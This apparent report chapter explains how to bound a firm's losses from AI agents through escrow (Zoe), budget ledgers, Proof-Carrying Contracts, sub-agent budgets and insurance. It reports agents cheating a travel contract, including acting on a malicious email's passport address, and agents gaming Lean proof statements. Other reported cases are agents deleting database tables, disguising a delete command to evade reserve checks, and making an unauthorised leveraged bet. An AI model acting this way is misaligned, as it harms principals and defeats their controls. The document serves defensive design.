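On-demand exit is the default. If a bidder uses it to withdraw just as an auction ends, the bidder receives either its winnings or a full refund, depending on which request takes effect first.

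A deadline needs a clock that everyone has agreed on. Agoric allows the clock to be a blockchain's block count, even if the contract runs on a different blockchain. If the blockchain used as the clock stops, the deadline never arrives.

Waiving the exit is much riskier. The system can detect a crash, but a contract that keeps running and never makes a decision could hold the money indefinitely. Contracts can also reject any offer that doesn't waive the exit, so an agent trying to complete a purchase may agree to waive it. The firm's software should refuse to make offers that waive the exit, or at least count the money as spent.

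The protection against crashed contracts was designed but not yet working when Agoric described it in 2020. By 2022, Agoric's documentation included commands, including one for use after an error, that shut down a contract and pay out all its open offers.

### Origins in capability security

Zoe grew out of capability security, in which a program can use an object only if another program has given it a reference to that object. A program without a reference to the firm's account can't act on it, so the system doesn't need a separate list of permissions.

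Miller, Morningstar and Frantz's *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000) applied this to contracts between parties who don't trust each other. Each new kind of contract seemed to need its own cryptographic protocol, and designing one for every contract people might want is too difficult and expensive. Their system, E, let programmers write the contract in terms of capabilities and produced the protocol automatically. They demonstrated it with a five-party covered call, which is an option to buy an asset at a fixed price, with the asset set aside in advance.

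Agoric later built a covered call on Zoe. The owner puts the asset in escrow until a deadline, and the option is an invitation to buy it. According to Agoric's *Covered Call*, the invitation states the asset, the price, the expiry date and the clock, so a buyer can check what is in escrow before paying for the option.

Between those two versions, Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh wrote an escrow contract in 42 lines of JavaScript. In *Swapsies on the Internet*, Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller (2015) then tried to specify exactly what such an escrow guarantees, and found that it guarantees less than they had expected.

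In their model, money and goods are held in purses, program objects that work like accounts. A simple escrow uses the seller's money purse to create a temporary purse, then moves the buyer's payment into it. But if the seller's purse is fake, the temporary purse may be fake too. When the escrow directs the fake temporary purse to collect $300 from the buyer's purse, the fake can take everything there and report that the transfer failed. The escrow then cancels the deal, and the buyer has lost its money.

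The corrected version first makes transfers of zero. Before giving the temporary purse access to the buyer's purse, the escrow tries to deposit zero from the temporary purse into the buyer's. A genuine purse accepts deposits only from purses it can trade with, such as those of the same issuer, so the buyer's purse rejects a fake temporary purse before any money is at risk.

Drossopoulou and colleagues proved by hand, in 16 pages, that the corrected code meets its specification. If a participant's own money and goods purses are genuine, a report of success means that the swap took place, and a report of failure means that it did not and that the attempt created no new risk for those purses. But the escrow can also report success when both goods purses are fake, because each fake can confirm the other as genuine. They concluded that no escrow could guarantee that everyone in a successful exchange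 was trustworthy. The buyer has to decide for itself which issuers to trust.

### Offers that ask for too little

Zoe enforces the offer as the agent wrote it. If the agent offers $300 and leaves the "want" field empty, the contract can take all $300 and give nothing back. Agoric's *Offer Safety* (2022) confirms that an empty want counts as satisfied, since the user asked for nothing. AP2's sample software has the same weakness with empty constraints.

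An empty want has legitimate uses, such as gifts and one-way payments, so Zoe can't forbid it. A seller could exploit this by telling the agent to leave the field blank, claiming that "the contract fills it in". A want can also be too small, for example if the agent asks for one picture instead of the whole dataset.

Let v(g) be the value to the firm of what it offers and v(w) the value of what it asks for. If the tokens are sound and prices don't change while they are in escrow, the most the firm can lose on the offer is

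v(g) − v(w),

or zero if that is negative, plus fees. Asking for too much is therefore a fairly harmless mistake, because the contract can't satisfy the offer and the firm gets a refund. Asking for too little can cost the firm everything it offered.

Ordinary code can catch many of these mistakes before the agent submits an offer. It can reject an empty want, limit the size of the give and, for tokens with a market price, require v(w) to be at least, say, 98% of v(g). The dataset has no market price, so code can't easily compare the values, and someone still has to judge whether the licence is worth $300.

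### What a contract can do within the rules

A contract can pass this test and still treat users badly. Suppose the seller instead holds an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The firm bids $300 and a rival bids $250, so the firm should get the licence for $250. A faulty contract could sell the licence to the rival and refund the firm. Sills acknowledges that Zoe would not prevent a contract from choosing the wrong winner. The contract could also charge the firm the full $300 for the licence. This would pass too, because the firm would get what it asked for, even though it would overpay by $50.

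The contract can even keep the difference between the buyer's offer and the seller's price for its author. In the original sale, the firm offered $300 and the seller asked for $280. The contract can create its own account inside Zoe, with an offer that gives nothing and requires nothing in return. Any result satisfies that offer, so the contract can move the spare $20 to that account. The firm can prevent this only by offering less or by checking the contract's code before accepting the invitation.

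The token may be worthless even when the contract works properly. *Contracts in distributed systems* (2011) describes a seller who promises snake oil and delivers it. The buyer pays for something useless, but the seller isn't dishonest under the formal definition because he kept every promise. A licence for a dataset with random labels would pass Zoe's test for the same reason.

Tokens that the contract issues need particular care. Zoe lets a contract create its own type of token, for example to represent shares in a pool. If the agent asks for 300 of those tokens, the contract can create them at no cost and exchange them for the firm's $300. The check on totals applies when tokens move between users, but it does not ensure that newly created tokens are worth anything.

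### Minimum-received limits

Traders on decentralised exchanges, where smart contracts run the trading, use a similar protection. The price can change before a signed transaction reaches the ledger, so the trader states the minimum it will accept. If the exchange can't deliver that much, the trade fails and the trader keeps its tokens but still pays the transaction fee.

The exchange's own contracts usually enforce the minimum, so a bug in them can leave the trader with less. On Ethereum, the trader must also normally give a contract permission to draw tokens from its wallet. Some applications request unlimited permission, which puts the wallet's entire balance of that token at risk, whereas Zoe's users risk only what they deposit.

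The minimum also tells other traders how bad a price the trader will accept. Suppose the firm wants to swap 300 guilders for florins, this time on an exchange that has 30,000 of each. Many exchanges set the price by keeping the product of the two reserves constant. Ignoring fees, the firm should receive

30,000 − 30,000² / 30,300 = 297.03 florins.

The agent allows for a 5% change in the price and sets the minimum at 282.18 florins. A trading program sees the transaction before it reaches the ledger and places one trade before it and another after it, which traders call a sandwich attack:

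| Trade | Guilders left in the exchange | Florins left in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker swaps 783.23 guilders for 763.30 florins | 30,783.23 | 29,236.70 |
| The firm swaps 300 guilders for 282.18 florins | 31,083.23 | 28,954.52 |
| The attacker swaps 763.30 florins for 798.37 guilders | 30,284.86 | 29,717.82 |

The firm gets 14.85 florins less than it should have, and the attacker makes about 15 guilders before fees. The attacker sizes the first trade to leave the firm with exactly its minimum. A larger first trade would be more profitable, but it would leave the firm with less than that minimum and cancel the firm's trade.

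With a 1% allowance, the firm could lose only about 3 florins, and fees might make the attack unprofitable. But a tight limit makes more trades fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons. The firm can instead send its transaction privately to the block producers, although it then has to trust whoever receives it not to exploit or leak it.

The limit must also be based on a reliable price. If the attacker moves the exchange's price before the agent asks for a quote, a minimum set 5% below that quote offers little protection.

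### Signed trading intents

A signed trading intent is a message such as "sell 300 guilders for at least 282.18 florins within ten minutes". Professional traders compete to fill the order, so the signer doesn't choose an exchange or a route. A smart contract checks the signature and the minimum before it moves the tokens. CoW Protocol and UniswapX work roughly like this. If nobody fills the order, the signer usually pays nothing.

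Competition among professional traders can get the firm a better price than its minimum. UniswapX, for example, can start with a high asking amount and lower it until someone accepts. But only the minimum is guaranteed. If just one professional trader is interested, or several collude, the firm may receive only its minimum of 282.18 florins, even though it would have received 297 at the market price.

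As in a slow atomic swap, whoever fills the intent has a free option until it expires, so a short expiry is safer.

An agent with a fixed stake is safest assuming that every trade will execute at its limit. If the firm would be unhappy with 282 florins, its agent should not sign for 282, however good the quoted price looks.

### Who has to be trusted

Zoe removes the need to trust the individual contract, but only for offer safety. The firm still has to trust Zoe, the software beneath it, the blockchain and the issuers of the tokens in its offer. Agoric describes Zoe as a smart contract written in JavaScript, so it can have bugs like any other. But because many contracts share Zoe's escrow code, reviewers can examine it much more thoroughly than each new auction or exchange.

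Agoric concedes in *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers* that offer safety is meaningless for a token whose issuer misbehaves. An issuer can defeat the guarantee without tampering with Zoe, by creating unlimited licences or erasing the firm's. A bad issuer does not affect offers in the same contract that involve only good issuers. For offers that mix the two, Agoric acknowledged that Zoe did not yet guarantee a prompt payout of the good tokens, and that Agoric had not worked out exactly how much offer safety such offers had.

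The same document considers a buyer who doesn't understand the contracts it is using. Suppose the firm pays $20 for an option to buy the dataset for $300 next week, but the option turns out to be meaningless. The firm has wasted the $20. But when it tries to use the option, it makes a new offer of $300 for the licence, which Zoe protects separately, so it can't lose the $300 unless it gets the licence. Splitting a purchase into separate offers can therefore limit the loss from a misunderstanding, provided the firm understands what each offer asks for.

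### Audits, proofs and current use

Agoric lists a 2021 audit of Zoe and its token system by the security company Least Authority, and later audits of other parts of the platform by Atredis Partners. The most formal work concerns SwingSet, the layer beneath Zoe that isolates programs from one another. According to Agoric's *The Path to Verified BLDs*, Informal Systems built a mathematical model of SwingSet and tested the code. The company reported fifteen findings, none of high severity.

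That work supports Zoe's foundations but does not prove offer safety. Agoric argues informally that safe changes preserve the guarantee. The argument is convincing as a description of the rules but doesn't show that the code follows them. *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers* calls for a formal treatment that would list everything a user relies on. *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open World*, a companion to the 2015 escrow paper, provides a logic for proofs of this kind. Agoric expects such proofs to work for offer safety but notes that they cannot show that payouts arrive.

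Agoric has since turned to Ymax, a product that spreads stablecoins across lending markets and other investments on several blockchains. *The Agoric Road Ahead* (Mihailescu, 2025) describes AI and other software planning the investments while smart contracts enforce safety rules. According to Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (2026), users had invested more than $16 million through Ymax by August 2026, while the product was still in early-access testing. The announcement does not mention Zoe, so the figure is weak evidence of how much money offer safety protects.

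Offer safety would in any case cover only part of what Ymax does. Zoe can check a reallocation of tokens in its custody, but once the money is in a lending market on another blockchain, getting it back depends on that market. Users also depend on the operator. Agoric's *#111 Ymax Portfolio Contract Beta Deployment* asked the community in 2025 to give the company the power to deploy and upgrade the Ymax contracts during testing. Atredis audited Ymax's contract on Ethereum and four other blockchains that year, and Ymax's *Smart Contract Address & Audit* reports that the developers fixed every issue the audit found. The audit does not cover later versions, so a principal using upgradeable contracts also has to trust whoever controls the upgrades.

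## Checking every action against one total budget

Offer safety applies to one offer at a time, but a task usually takes many actions of different kinds. To train its classifier, the firm's agent buys a dataset, rents machines, pays for calls to language models and may try a second seller if the first disappoints. The firm's $500 stake must cover all these actions.

Giving each action its own limit works poorly because it can block spending that fits the total budget. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a family with 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps the family within its budget, but it also rejects one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900 in total. Checking each night against a single running total would allow any combination of prices that adds up to 2,000 euros or less.

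### Reserving the worst case

Let B be the budget and R the total reserved so far. Before an action that could cost up to m, software outside the agent checks whether

R + m ≤ B.

If the action fits within the budget, the software adds m to R and only then sends the action. Otherwise it refuses the action. As long as no action costs more than its reservation, the total cost cannot exceed R, and R never exceeds B.

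The software has to record the reservation before sending an order because the seller may charge as soon as it receives the order. If the software waited for a confirmation and crashed before receiving it, the charge would be missing from the total. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents and controls their resources, releases a reservation if it can certify that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the maximum toward the total.

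Here is how the firm's $500 might develop. The card issuer may add a fee of up to $9 to a foreign purchase.

| Event | Response | Reserved total | Settled payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the dataset for $300 plus the fee | Accept | $309 | $0 |
| It requests a computing job that can cost up to $120 | Accept | $429 | $0 |
| It requests a second job that can cost up to $100 | Refuse, because the total would be $529 | $429 | $0 |
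| The dataset payment settles at $306 | Release $3 | $426 | $306 |
| The first job ends with a final bill of $70 | Release $50 | $376 | $376 |
| The agent requests the second job again | Accept | $476 | $376 |
| The seller promises a $300 refund for bad labels, and the agent orders a $290 replacement plus the fee | Refuse, because the total would be $775 | $476 | $376 |
| The refund arrives and nobody can reverse it | Release $300 | $176 | $76 |
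| The agent orders the replacement again | Accept | $475 | $76 |

Counting only settled payments would break the bound. Nothing has settled when the agent requests the second job, so the whole $500 would appear to be available. The software could then approve a $500 job, bringing the firm's commitments to $929. Counting the promised refund before it arrives would also break the bound, because the firm would have committed $775 if the seller never paid it.

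Even the correct version limits only the firm's net spending. By the end, as much as $775 may have left its accounts, with $300 coming back. If the firm wants to limit gross spending, refunds must never free up budget. Ciliberto and colleagues use this stricter rule in their example payment ledger, which never removes or lowers an entry.

An action with no maximum cost never fits the budget. If the agent tries to accept terms that make the firm cover the seller's legal costs without limit, the software should block the action, however unlikely a lawsuit is.

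### Charges that keep growing

A rented machine costs more the longer it runs, and it goes on charging while it shuts down. Ciliberto and colleagues handle this by setting aside enough money to stop. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the running machines can charge, p the time until the next check and h the longest time a shutdown can take. The software can leave the machines running until the next check only if

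b + r(p + h) ≤ B.

Suppose the firm allows $190 for machines that cost $12 an hour in total, checks the bill every 30 minutes and needs up to 15 minutes to shut the machines down. The software must keep $9 free to cover those 45 minutes, so it stops the machines if a check finds a bill above $181. If the agent rents 20 times as many machines, the rate rises to $240 an hour and the software must keep $180 free. It would then stop them at the first check that finds a bill above $10.

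This rule would have caught the runaway servers in InfoQ's cloud case within one checking period instead of a day later. But it needs a reliable maximum rate, a reliable shutdown time and a current figure for the bill. To keep that figure current, the software should calculate b from the machines it has started rather than wait for the provider's statement.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Checking a budget takes only addition, but a principal may also want to control where documents go or which suppliers the agent uses. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, Proof-Carrying Contracts, the parties write such requirements as clauses, which are precise statements that must hold at every moment. The system checks a proof before each action.

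Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model gives the ratings, using a prompt that both sides fix when they sign.

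The family also puts the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow. The agency collects it by proving that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that holds the passport, the escrow and the payment credentials. Each action goes through four steps:

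1. The agent requests an action, such as booking a room for up to 900 euros, and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock works out what the proof must establish, which is that every clause will hold throughout the action, whatever the hotel replies and whatever information the agent can't see.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

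Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to cheat:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Ask for the Belvedere's rating, then ask again | 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer |
| Book the Aurora, rated 8, for up to 900 euros | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
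| Collect the fee before the visa arrives | Rejected |
| Collect the fee with the bookings and visa in place | Accepted, and the agency receives 300 euros |

The Airlock rejects requests that result from the agency's conflict of interest or the malicious email because no valid proof exists for them, so it doesn't need to detect the conflict or the email.

The family can pay up to 2,300 euros, because the 300-euro escrow is separate from the 2,000-euro travel budget. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked the hotels, the family recovers the escrow but may still owe up to 2,000 euros for rooms it can't use. To avoid this, the family could add a clause that allows only refundable bookings until the visa arrives.

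### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for every sequence of requests and proofs that an agent might submit. It rests on four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The description of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs, including changes that other people cause.
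- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock's software runs as specified.

The proof goes through the actions in order. The clauses hold at the start, by the assumption about the control routine. Suppose they hold when an action begins. If the control routine is acting, it preserves them by assumption. If the agent is acting, the Airlock has checked a proof that every outcome in the tool's description preserves them, and the actual outcome is one of these. The clauses therefore hold when the action ends, and the same argument applies to the next action.

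Preparing a proof takes time, and the situation may change meanwhile, so each proof must remain valid while the control routine takes a stated number of steps. If the routine takes more steps than that before the Airlock can act on the request, the agent has to submit a new proof.

The theorem can establish that the agency collects its fee only after meeting the goal, and that either payment or termination begins by the deadline. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will accomplish anything, and it can't guarantee that a bank will complete the transfer.

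### From correct records to a safe world

The clauses apply to the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its actual money and passport. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add three conditions.

Fidelity means that the records remain a true description of the world. For payments, let r_j be the amount the Airlock reserves for payment j, u_j the limit it gives the payment provider and a_j the amount the provider actually charges. Fidelity requires

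a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j for every payment.

The Airlock can ensure that the limit u_j is no higher than the reservation r_j by recording each reservation before it contacts the provider. But whether the charge a_j stays within u_j depends on the provider. If the provider lets charges exceed the limit by 3%, the Airlock has to reserve the extra 3%.

Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If the hotel cancels after confirming a room, "the hotel confirmed the room" is still true, but "the hotel is holding the room" is not. A contract that pays the agency for rooms the family can use must base payment on the second statement, which stays true only if the hotel honors the booking.

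Clauses are adequate if they are strong enough to give the parties the protection they want. For the budget, this is simple arithmetic, because if the reservations total at most B and each charge stays within its reservation, the charges also total at most B. Other requirements are easier to get wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so an agent could satisfy it with a useless trip. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that no clause mentions.

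Isolation means the agent can affect the protected money, data and records only through requests to the Airlock. Suppose the agent also has the family's card number and spends 500 euros directly. The Airlock's records are then wrong if they don't show the payment. The tool descriptions could instead account for possible payments like this at any time, but then the agent could never prove that an action would stay within the budget, and the Airlock would have to reject everything.

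If all three conditions hold along with the earlier assumptions, the guarantee extends to the world itself and still holds for every agent, so the family could replace the agency's AI model without redoing the analysis.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but Lean can't check that a payment provider respects its limits, that the agent has no second card or that the clauses match the family's wishes. It also can't ensure that the Airlock requires a proof of the right statement. Agents using an earlier system for submitting Lean proofs exploited changes to the notation, which can make a hard statement trivial. The Airlock therefore has to write the statement itself.

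### Ten agents and one budget

Stakes add up across agents as they do across tasks, so a firm that gives each of n agents a separate limit s can lose n × s. Splitting one $500 stake evenly among ten agents caps the total loss at $500, but then each agent has only $50 and none can buy a $300 dataset. A shared ledger keeps the total at $500 while letting any agent use what remains.

The ledger must check the balance and reserve the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, two requests can use the same money, as when an agent uses the same AP2 mandate twice. If $380 of the $500 budget is already reserved and two agents both read the balance before either reserves $120, the reserved total rises to $620.

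In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this problem with a parent agent that gives the same budget to several sub-agents at once. The agents overspent in all 30 trials with an ordinary counter, but never with three more careful designs, including a counter that only one agent can use at a time. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 open-source agent projects. These cases came from a search for complaints about cost, so they show that the problem recurs across projects but not how common it is.

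Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a shared ledger for payments, database changes and other actions with lasting effects. It works in three steps:

1. **Quote:** software estimates how much the action could cost compared with a safe alternative, such as drafting the payment for a person to approve. This step reserves nothing.
2. **Bind:** if that amount fits the remaining budget, the ledger reserves it in a single uninterrupted step and issues a signed token for this exact action. If it doesn't fit, the software uses the safe alternative or asks a person.
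3. **Commit:** the software that carries out actions accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the relevant data have not changed since the quote. Otherwise the agent needs a new quote or has to accept the safe alternative.

Two agents can both receive a quote for the last $120, but only one can bind it. This is an inference from the ledger's design, because Chen reports no test with agents competing for the same budget.

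Chen's reserves are statistical estimates, so they don't set a true maximum on losses. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed total reserves. The tests used α = 5%. If that 5% is divided equally over 100 actions, each reserve must be large enough with probability 99.95%. If losses do exceed the reserves, the theorem doesn't limit by how much. The guarantee also requires the estimates to remain accurate for whatever actions the agent chooses, which is a strong assumption if an attacker controls the agent.

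Chen's tests mostly measured how much the agents could do at each budget. In the database tests, Chen replayed 360 sequences of requests from three AI models. Budgets up to 5,500 units blocked every action that needed a reserve, and there were no losses. At 6,500 units, 53% of the sequences included a destructive action, and the average loss was $947. Without control, the three models had caused average losses of $988 to $1,226.

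In a smaller live test, three models cleaned up a real database. With a budget of 500 units and safe alternatives for refused actions, the system prevented the losses in all 30 runs. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted an important table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The system allowed these deletions, as designed, because each caused a loss of $1,350, well within the reserve of about 6,359 units.

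The stress tests exposed two ways to make an action look cheaper than it was. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons required none, because the system treated each one as a small payment. Chen's solution adds up the payments E to each customer over a period and reserves

1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50.

The ten coupons then need 675 units too, and the software reserves the whole amount before issuing the first one. This closes the gap for one customer, but the first $50 still needs no reserve. If the firm applies the formula to each customer separately, an agent could give $50 to each of 100 customers and spend $5,000 with no reserve. To set a strict limit, a firm should count every payment from the first cent.

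In the other attack, an agent hid a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose database request. The system reserved 230 units instead of 1,000 and let the command run. Chen's remedy is to have ordinary code identify the command before the system decides how much to reserve, but that code covers only the patterns in the test. A misclassified action can get around the budget even if the ledger's arithmetic is correct.

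A shared ledger also lets one faulty agent spend the whole budget. To prevent this, a firm can limit each agent to $300 of the $500. These limits can add up to more than $500 because the shared total still applies.

### Budgets for sub-agents

Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate further. If each one passes on its own limit in full, the possible loss grows with every agent added. Suppose the firm's agent has a $500 limit and starts three sub-agents, each of which starts three more. If each of the 13 agents has a separate $500 limit, the firm could lose $6,500.

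The remedy is to make every agent pay for its sub-agents out of its own budget. Let B_A be agent A's budget and c_A the most it spends directly. The rule is

c_A + the sum of the budgets it gives its sub-agents ≤ B_A.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent follows this rule, the whole group stays within the first agent's budget. An agent without sub-agents can spend at most its own budget. If all of A's sub-agents and their descendants stay within the budgets A gave them, A's whole branch stays within B_A. Repeating this step from the lowest agents up to the first one proves the result. Retries don't break the bound because they draw on the same budget. The software can also check the division of the budget before any agent starts, if it knows the whole plan.

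For example, the firm's agent could keep $60, give $320 to a sub-agent that buys the dataset, and give $120 to another that runs the computing jobs. If the second sub-agent adds two helpers, their budgets have to come out of its $120.

Fixed shares can leave money with agents that don't need it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) suggests dividing the money equally, by the expected difficulty of each part, or by negotiation, and holding back 10 to 15% for unexpected costs. When an agent finishes, its unused money returns to a common pool. This is safe only if the pool treats pending charges as spent. If the dataset buyer finishes with a $309 order still outstanding, it can return only $11 of its $320.

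*Agent libOS* charges each of a sub-agent's expenses to the sub-agent's own budget, to the budget of the agent that started it, and so on up to the top. A sub-agent can't spend more than what remains in any budget above it, even if its own limit is higher.

Programmers can easily make a mistake here, such as copying a budget they should have divided. Khan's software uses the rules of the programming language Rust to prevent this. A program that copies a budget, or uses it again after giving it away, doesn't compile. A correctly written counter limits spending just as well, so the benefit is catching the error before the program runs. But this protection works only within one running program. If the sub-agents run on different companies' systems, they still need a shared ledger or separate wallets with fixed amounts.

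Ciliberto and colleagues have so far proved their guarantees for one agent under one contract. They leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper.

### Refused actions and specification work

A system that reserves the worst-case cost of each action will refuse some actions that the budget could have covered. It will refuse more of them the further the worst case exceeds the usual cost. For calls to language models, Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times.

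Reserving more than a call usually costs matters less if the agent makes its calls one at a time, because each reservation ends once the final cost is known. If a call usually costs 50 cents and the software reserves $3, the agent has to stop with up to $3 unspent. But if it makes 50 such calls at once, the software reserves $150 for work that usually costs $25.

Better estimates reduce the waste. Khan's adaptive method lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Using the model's own tokenizer to count each request's tokens, the units of text providers charge for, brought the median reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call. Khan warns that none of these methods gives a reliable maximum for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length does not cover. For those models, the firm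 needs the provider to enforce a limit.

Sometimes no budget is both safe and useful. In Chen's database tests, the reserve for deleting a table was nearly five times the loss the deletion caused in the live test. A firm that can't afford such a reserve has to do without such actions or have a person approve each one.

Someone also has to write the rules, which means describing what each tool can do, stating the clauses precisely and checking that together they express what the principal wants. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common services such as payments and bookings. They also propose using AI assistants to draft clauses and look for unwanted outcomes the clauses would allow. They have not yet measured how well this works, how often agents find the required proofs in time or what the system costs to run.

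Deciding what to prove will probably be harder than finding the proofs. Many of the proofs need only arithmetic, and AI systems have become good at writing formal proofs, but no error message appears when the statement to be proved is missing a clause.

The firm doesn't need formal proofs for the $500 task because ordinary code can check whether R + m is at most B, and a prepaid wallet can serve as a backup if that code fails. Proof-Carrying Contracts make more sense when money is only one of several things to protect, as with the family's passport, and when many principals can share the cost of writing and reviewing the same contract.

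## Collateral and insurance for losses that cannot be prevented

A budget check can stop the firm's agent from spending more than $500, but it can't be used to predict whether the $500 will be well spent. For some tasks, nobody can know that until the agent has spent the money.

Suppose the firm hires an outside company's trading agent to invest $500 for a month, for a fee of $5. Escrow can hold the fee until the month is over, but not the $500, because the agent needs that money to trade. If the agent loses all of it, the firm gets its $5 back but still loses the $500.

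*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads its parameters, makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. If both currencies exist as tokens, a swap with a minimum rate would prevent this. But a bank transfer to a dealer has no such condition, and neither does a month of trading. In those cases, the user can only limit how much they entrust to the agent or get someone else to promise to cover part of the loss.

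### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua and colleagues built their Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, around this difference. Fee-only tasks, such as writing a report, put only the fee at risk, so escrow is enough. Fund-involving tasks require the user to hand over money before anyone can judge the result. For these, the standard handles the fee on one track and the entrusted sum on another, called the "principal track" ("principal" here means a sum of money).

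Collateral and an underwriter protect the entrusted sum. Collateral is money that the agent's provider deposits and can forfeit if the job fails. An underwriter assesses a risk and agrees to bear it in return for a premium. In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, a $2 fee, the deadlines and the test for success.
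2. The provider asks the underwriter for cover. The underwriter offers it for a premium of $0.20, if the provider deposits $1 of collateral.
3. The user pays the premium and puts the fee in escrow, and the provider deposits the collateral.
4. The settlement software releases the $10. If an AI assistant acts for the user, the assistant must approve the release, and so must either the user or the underwriter.
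5. The provider exchanges the money and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt. An evaluator compares it with the agreement.
6. If the exchange succeeded, the provider receives its fee and recovers its collateral. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the user recovers the fee and can claim the loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit.

If the underwriter declines the job or the provider refuses to deposit collateral, the user can sign an override and go ahead without cover. Only a human can sign it, so a manipulated assistant can't waive the protection. But the override puts the whole sum at risk again, so a firm with a fixed stake should sign one only if the sum is no larger than its stake.

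### What cover does to the worst case

Suppose the firm entrusts $500 to the trading agent and pays $20 for $400 of cover. The provider deposits $150 of collateral, which goes towards the $400 if the firm has a valid claim. The agent then loses everything:

| What happens to the claim | The firm recovers | The firm's loss, including the premium |
|---|---|---|
| The underwriter pays in full | $400 | $120 |
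| The claim is valid, but the underwriter has no money | $150 | $370 |
| The claim fails | $0 | $520 |

The insurance does not restrict what the agent can do. The firm's loss stays at $120 only if the underwriter is solvent and the policy's wording covers what went wrong. If the claim fails, the firm is $20 worse off than it would have been without insurance.

How much the firm can entrust with a $500 stake therefore depends on whether it counts on the insurance. Let M be the sum entrusted, C the cover and Π the premium. After a total loss, the firm is down M − C + Π if the underwriter pays and M + Π if it doesn't. With $400 of cover and a $20 premium, the firm can entrust $880 if it counts on being paid and $480 if it doesn't. If it entrusts $880 and the claim fails, it loses $900.

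Both formulas assume that the agent can't lose more than M. With borrowed money, the agent might use $500 to hold a $5,000 position, and a 15% fall in price would then cost $750. The firm would lose its $500 and owe another $250, so the trading account has to forbid borrowing.

The policy's wording matters because an underwriter pays only for the failures that the policy lists, known as triggers. Bank records can usually show that a transfer was unauthorised, but it is much harder to prove that an agent misunderstood what its user wanted. If the agent buys a share it was allowed to buy and the price falls by 80%, the loss is probably just the result of a bad investment, which few underwriters would want to cover.

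### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs. The median job involved about $55, though some were far larger, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Their underwriter estimates the chance of failure p and sets the collateral D and the premium Π:

D = M / (1 + e^(−k(p − m)))

Π = p(M − D)(1 + λ)

Here m is the chance of failure at which the collateral equals half the sum, and k determines how sharply the collateral rises around that point. The loading λ is what the underwriter adds to its expected payout to cover its costs, profit and bad luck. For a $500 job with m = 20%, k = 10 and λ = 20%, the formulas give:

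| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | Chance that the provider agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $91 | $25 | 75% |
| 15% | $189 | $56 | 60% |
| 30% | $366 | $48 | 32% |

The riskiest job has a lower premium than the middle one because the collateral covers more of the loss. The last column follows from the simulation's further assumption that the chance of a provider agreeing falls steadily from 90% when the collateral is negligible to 10% when it equals the whole sum. If the provider refuses, half of the users go ahead uninsured and the rest cancel.

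When risk estimates were perfectly accurate, raising the loading from 0 to 100% reduced the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, users' losses were 61% lower at the lowest loading and 24% lower at the highest. Failures fell by 12 to 23%, because collateral requirements stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

The underwriter lost $1,412 with no loading and made $3,419 with a 10% loading. The paper concludes that underwriters need a positive loading. This is surely right, but the $1,412 loss is weak evidence for it. With accurate estimates and no loading, premiums equal expected payouts, so whether the underwriter makes or loses money depends on chance.

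Mistakes by the underwriter had much larger effects. When it failed to recognise any risk, it covered 82% of jobs for free and finished $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% when the underwriter badly underestimated risk. However, the simulation treats every covered user as fully repaid even when the underwriter has run out of money, and it doesn't count premiums as losses. In a real market, many of those users would have gone unpaid.

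A simulation like this can show how the rules interact. For example, cover can be popular because its premiums are too low to sustain it. The simulation can't show how often real agents fail or how real providers react to collateral demands, because the researchers chose those numbers. Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real-world rates, and they expect estimating risk to be harder than building the settlement system.

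### Enough money to pay every claim

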